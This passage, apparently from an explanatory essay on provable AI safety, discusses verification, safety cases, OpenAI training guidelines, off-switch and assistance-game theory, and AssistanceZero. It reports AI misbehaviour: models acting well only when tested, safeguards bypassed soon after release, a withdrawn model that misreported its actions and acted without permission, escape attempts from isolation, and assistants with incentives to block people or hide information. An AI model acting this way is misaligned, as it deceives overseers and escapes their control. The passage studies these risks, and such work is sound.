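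In a reply published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that the people Dickson criticizes did not make the claim the essay disputes. They proposed synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a developer could prove that a machine never makes them. This is a good answer for the listed sequences, but it doesn't cover dangerous ones that nobody has listed. Dickson's objection does apply to the harder version that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose, in which an AI verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

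Dickson also mostly takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Their definition also allows an upper limit on the probability of harm, and they want the world model to include its own uncertainty. But this weakens the guarantee, because a limit that depends on an estimated ε is no more reliable than the estimate. This is close to Dickson's point that engineers get estimates about the physical world, not guarantees.

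Defenders also answer that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them easy, as the developer did by adding the gate, rather than verify whatever system they are given. This makes it much easier to prove what a program does, but it helps less with proving that the program never harms anything else. A developer can prove that Harriet's program never uses memory it shouldn't. But to prove that none of the program's ordinary requests will trigger an unknown bug in some hotel's database, the developer would also need a model of that database, including its bugs.

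Harm to people is even harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and on what the listener does with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a system optimizes against it. Dickson points out that a true statement or a real photograph can mislead people when taken out of context.

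Dalrymple and colleagues have two general replies. First, they argue that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. Second, they argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous machine needs only a model good enough for one plan to work, whereas a verifier needs one that covers every way the machine could do harm. People might also be unable to interpret or check the machine's model.

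The critics have the better case about outcomes that depend on people or other living things, but their arguments are much weaker against verified software and hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues say that verified kill switches and secure sensors may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics claim that formal proof of beneficial AI behavior is mathematically impossible, usually citing Rice's theorem. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No checker can correctly decide such a property for every possible program in a finite time. Nayebi's result about checking agents for corrigibility is of the same kind.

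These theorems rule out a single checker that always stops with a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. They still allow proofs about particular programs, such as the gate. They also allow a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and a rule that refuses to run any program that gets that answer. Proof-carrying code avoids the problem in this way, because the computer only checks the proof it receives. As a result, it rejects some safe programs whose developers can't find a proof.

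*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses undecidability to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, an existential risk research center at the University of Cambridge, points out that many popular accounts took this to show that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. If that were right, researchers would also have to abandon the established field of formal verification.

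For a language model, the obstacle to proof is usually size, not undecidability. Suppose a model reads prompts that are 1,000 word fragments long, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, and always stops after a fixed number of steps. Trying every prompt would in principle show whether the model ever produces a certain forbidden sentence, but there are 10^5,000 prompts, far too many to try. People would also have to be able to specify the forbidden sentence.

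### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can still make a *safety case* for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that this is an organized argument, built to withstand challenge, that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. The practice comes from industries where accidents can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In a policy quoted in the 2025 overview *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic promised to develop a similar "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

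A safety case can include proofs. For Harriet's spending limit, the developer might argue for three claims:

- The gate never lets through more than $2,000 a month. The induction proves this.
- The payment company charges each request once. In 100,000 past payments, there was no double charge. If payments in future are like those in the past, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about three in 100,000. Over 40 bookings, the chance of no double charge is then at least 99.88 percent.
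- The language model has no other way to charge the card. A security team tried for a month and didn't find one.

The third claim is the weakest, because a month without success shows only that this team didn't find a way. It is also hard to quantify. Larger-scale testing has the same limitation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A system that can recognize a test might also behave well only during tests.

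Clean test records can also look stronger than they are. A self-driving car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without one. If a car covers that distance without the test driver intervening, the record supports only a failure rate below about three per million miles at the usual 95 percent confidence, and only if the roads and the other drivers stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the rate would probably be below one per million miles, but the record doesn't support that bound at 95 percent confidence.

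OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

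The guidelines contain practices, not theorems. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, they include penalizing models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested, and having the company's strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments. A live monitor would automatically pause a run if it detected serious misbehavior. The guidelines cover training but not deployment. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The developer's own employees would therefore judge whether the evidence is enough, whereas anyone with a proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid.

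OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases as one of its processes. The company also wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's disposition to act as intended, to prevent harm during research. It therefore relies heavily on isolating models, and it considers it responsible to train the most advanced ones without live internet access. Most of the protection comes from this isolation, which corresponds to the gate in the booking example.

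OpenAI had already decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. According to a company interview quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mowshowitz does not know whether the new guidelines would be enough, but he thinks fully implementing them would be a very large improvement on current practice.

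## Proof as a guide to design

Russell thinks a theorem can guide AI designers without being exactly true of the world, just as a calculation for a perfectly rigid beam can guide an engineer.

### The rigid beam

An engineer can easily calculate the forces on a beam if she assumes it is rigid. She then checks whether those forces would bend a real steel beam by more than a tiny amount. If they would, she recalculates with a beam that bends; otherwise, she can be reasonably confident that her calculation applies to the real building. Russell describes her as removing unrealistic assumptions until she is fairly confident that the remaining ones are true enough. Then she tests the finished structure, although a successful test doesn't prove that the same design will work elsewhere.

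Researchers have treated the off-switch theorem in a similar way, replacing its perfect human with one who makes mistakes, minds being asked or lacks facts that the machine has. But the engineer's method depends on knowing how steel bends. A typical steel beam 20 centimeters deep and 4 meters long, resting on a support at each end, sags about 3 millimeters under a one-tonne load at its middle. The sag is proportional to the load until the steel gives way. Before building anything, the engineer can therefore calculate how wrong the rigid-beam assumption is. An AI designer would need a similar rule for how much harm follows from a small departure from a theorem's assumptions.

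### How much harm a small error does

Under some assumptions, such a rule is easy to derive. Suppose Harriet's answers are wrong with probability ε, whatever the stakes, and the machine has the correct prior and the correct value of ε. Deferring to her is worth G − ε(G + L), where G is the expected gain from the good cases and L the expected loss from the bad ones. The machine takes its best option, so her mistakes lower her expected utility by at most ε(G + L). For Russell's hotel, with utilities from −40 to 60, G + L is 26. An error rate of 1 percent lowers her expected utility by at most 0.26 out of 18, and an error rate of 2 percent by at most 0.52.

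The assistant's behavior can change much more abruptly. In Neth's version, with utilities from −10 to 90, the assistant stops asking once ε passes about 1.2 percent. Harriet is then only 0.5 worse off than if her answers were perfect, however unreliable they become, because the assistant no longer uses them. A small error is therefore enough to make it false that the assistant always defers, even though Harriet still loses little.

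A wrong prior is more dangerous. Suppose the machine's probability for every event is within one percentage point of the truth. If Harriet's utility always lies between −40 and 60, she loses at most 1 unit on average when the machine acts on the wrong prior. But suppose one hotel in a hundred would lose her a million units, and the machine's prior leaves these hotels out and contains no other harm. The machine could then book without asking, and she would lose 10,000 units on average. So the rule works only if the stakes are limited, and Russell is worried about machines that could affect the future of humanity.

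A machine that infers preferences from behavior also needs a rule for handling errors in its model of people. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for such a rule in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, a learner watches a person act and infers the preferences that make those actions most probable under its model.

The first result from Hong and colleagues is discouraging, and it applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model, any set of observed actions and any margin of error, however small, there could be a person whose behavior stays within that margin of the model in every situation but whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing her behavior only at the exact actions the learner saw. They think this is unlikely in practice.

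Their second result is closer to what the engineer has. If θ is the list of numbers that describes the person's preferences and θ′ is the learner's estimate, then

average of |θ′ − θ|² ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is how far the predicted probabilities of her actions are from the true ones, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when her behavior reveals more about her preferences. This constant must be above zero, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this rules out a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla but would switch to vanilla if the chocolate got better.

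Suppose a hotel is worth exactly 0 to Harriet. A noisily rational model with β = 10 predicts that she will approve it half the time, but she actually approves it 51 percent of the time. With enough data, the learner will estimate the hotel's value at about 0.4. If it considers only utilities between −10 and 10, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.5. If it considers utilities from −40 to 60, that bound rises to about 4, because Harriet nearly always approves very good hotels and her answers reveal little about exactly how good they are.

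Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is "a rather opaque condition" and that nobody has shown it usually holds. They also object to the assumption that one set of preferences fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that strong log-concavity fails in a simple navigation problem. But in their experiments, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred preferences.

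Even where the formula holds, it limits the error in the preferences but doesn't limit the harm that error causes. Hong and colleagues explain that a machine may later use the preferences in a new environment, where a small disagreement can lead to a large loss. Nayebi's bound applies directly to safety violations, but in the worked example, it allowed a 16 percent chance of a violation in a single round with errors of 0.01. No one has a rule for assistance games as general and dependable as the one for steel.

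### Strong assumptions and weak ones

Without such a rule, it is hard to escape Neth's dilemma that stronger assumptions let us prove more, but about fewer machines. He puts the burden of proof on supporters of assistance games. To show that failures to defer will be rare, they would have to argue that real machines are very likely to maximize expected utility, be certain that they will update correctly, and have perfect access to human preferences.

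The rigid-beam analogy suggests a partial answer. An almost rigid beam gives almost the same result as a rigid one, so the engineer's assumption doesn't have to be exactly true. Neth's dilemma is most serious for all-or-nothing conclusions such as "the machine always defers". A limit on how much Harriet can lose may still hold under weaker assumptions if the stakes are also limited. Designers can sometimes limit the stakes, as the gate did by capping the program's spending at $2,000 a month, but they can't do this for an action whose possible harm nobody knows how to cap.

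### How uncertain to make the machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from their analysis of the off-switch game that designers should represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

In a simulation of a designer and her customers, the machine gets one noisy reading of what an action is worth to each customer. If the designer programs the machine to treat the reading as noisier than it is, the machine becomes more uncertain, which makes it more deferential but less valuable.

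In an earlier example, Harriet is worse off whether the assistant overestimates or underestimates the standard deviation. The assistant expects a hotel to be worth 10 to her, and she is noisily rational with β = 10. If the correct standard deviation is 10, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth only 8.75, because the harm from her mistakes outweighs the benefit of her answers. An assistant that believes the standard deviation is 20 will ask anyway, leaving her 1.25 worse off. If the correct standard deviation is 20, asking is worth 12.10, but an assistant that believes the standard deviation is 10 will book without asking, leaving her 2.10 worse off.

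The loss from exaggerated uncertainty grows when there are more options, because the machine also has to choose which one to propose. Suppose hotels are worth 0 to Harriet on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the assistant gets a reading of each hotel with an error of the same size. It proposes one hotel, and Harriet, who is now rational, says yes or no. An assistant that is far too uncertain might ignore the readings and propose a hotel at random. The average values are then:

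| Hotels available | Assistant ignores the readings | Assistant uses them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 22 |

Harriet's answer makes up for the assistant's ignorance when there is only one hotel, but if there are ten, she can reject a bad proposal without being able to point the assistant to a better hotel.

The incentive to defer moves in the opposite direction. With ten hotels, Δ is 8 for the assistant that ignores the readings but averages only about 0.7 for the one that uses them, because that assistant has usually found a hotel Harriet will like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in their simulation. They conclude that giving a machine an incentive to accept oversight will probably be harder when its decisions are more complex.

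The paper's advice is hard to follow because the designer has to know how tastes vary and how noisy the readings are to match the correct calculation. The paper leaves the effects of getting the model wrong to future work, and also suggests looking for machines that would behave well with many kinds of human.

### An assistant that builds houses

Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley have built a working assistant from the framework. In *AssistanceZero*, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. Both can place and break blocks. They share a reward, which goes up by one for every change that brings the house closer to the plan and down by one for every change that moves it further away. There are over 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

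Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a popular reinforcement learning method called PPO, in which the assistant learns directly from the rewards. The resulting assistant built none of the house, and the best of many variants built about 7 percent of it. At the start of training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

In one variant, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This gave it a clearer signal to learn from, but they warned that the assistant was no longer playing an assistance game and could be dangerous. It might have an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. The theory was useful here because it showed this risk.

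The successful algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests moves for the assistant and estimates the remaining reward. A search procedure then simulates sequences of moves and scores them by their average reward over the plans that the network's predictions allow. The procedure is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level.

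Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others, trained in ways that resemble common practice. One predicted the player's next move, much as a code-completion tool does. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. All three helped a simulated player:

| Assistant | Actions by the player | Share of the house built by the assistant |
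|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The imitating assistant had only nine recorded games with the expert to learn from, so it may have done badly for lack of data. Laidlaw and colleagues also made no comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that people prefer. They thought RLHF would be hard to apply, because people would have to judge isolated moves such as a step to the left.

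In a user study, 16 people each built a house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitating assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

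Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much work the assistant saved and how helpful people found it, but they did not prove these benefits. They also did not bound how far the trained network falls short of the best possible assistant. The game has no off switch, so they could not test whether the assistant would disable one. They argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive because the reward depends on what the person wants, not on her approval. The experiments did not test this, and Emmons and colleagues had already shown that an assistant with exactly the right goal may still hide information.

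### Assistance games and deep learning

Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's who has worked on assistance games, calls them "math poetry about what we want". He means that they describe how an AI system should behave but not how to build it. He divides the problem into deciding what an AI system should do and getting it to do that. Assistance games address the first part and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) addresses the second, so the two are compatible. But Shah considers the second part more pressing and spends most of his time on it, because nobody knows how to ensure that training produces a network that reasons like the machine in an assistance game.

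Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, goes further and thinks, with moderate confidence, that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Shah disagrees. He points out that today's chatbots behave much more like assistants than like autonomous agents, which he counts as a successful prediction, but he thinks the research probably did little to bring this about.

AssistanceZero shows that researchers can train neural networks to play assistance games, and others have begun to apply the framework to language models. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that language-model agents often misjudge what users want because the agents do not reliably track their own uncertainty about it. The paper extends assistance games to goals that change over time and that people express in ordinary language.

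*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that decides when to ask clarifying questions. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions. Like the policy in *Value of Information*, it asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking.

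In a test with household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent, and it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often acted first. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer.

REVOIR partly avoids Shah's problem because its developers wrote the rule for asking questions by hand, instead of hoping that training would produce one. But the rule relies on a language model's judgments about what the user means and how good each outcome would be, and nobody has proved those judgments accurate. The users in these tests were also language models.

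### What a failed proof can reveal

When critics show that a theorem fails once its assumptions change, proponents of proof also reply that the reason a proof fails can expose a danger before anyone has built the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks.

A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. For the second, the next block must go at the side. The robot infers her goal in the standard way, by assuming she acts as if she were building alone.

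Suppose she wants the second shape and puts her block at the side. The robot reasons that a person who wanted the second shape would always do this, and one who wanted the first would do it half the time. The move therefore doubles the odds of the second shape. If b is the probability that the robot gave the second shape beforehand, the new probability is

2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. The robot then still thinks she wants the first shape, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong one. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have put its own at the side, with the same result. Neither of her moves can get her the shape she wants, even though the robot shares her goal and considered the right shape possible from the start. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she never makes a mistake.

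The calculation also suggests a repair. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person takes its reaction into account when she moves. A person who wanted the first shape would put her block on top, because that would leave no doubt about her goal. A block at the side therefore means she wants the second shape. They prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the person's goal in one step and leads to optimal play for the rest of the game. She can then get any shape she wants, whatever the robot believed at first.

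The repair adds an assumption, that the person takes the robot into account. A person who wants the first shape but gives no thought to the robot might still start at the side, and the repaired robot would then build the second. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate, the repaired robot responds more to what she does, so she has more control over the result. In this example, she can get either shape once she knows how the robot will interpret her moves, whereas knowing this would not have helped her with the original robot.
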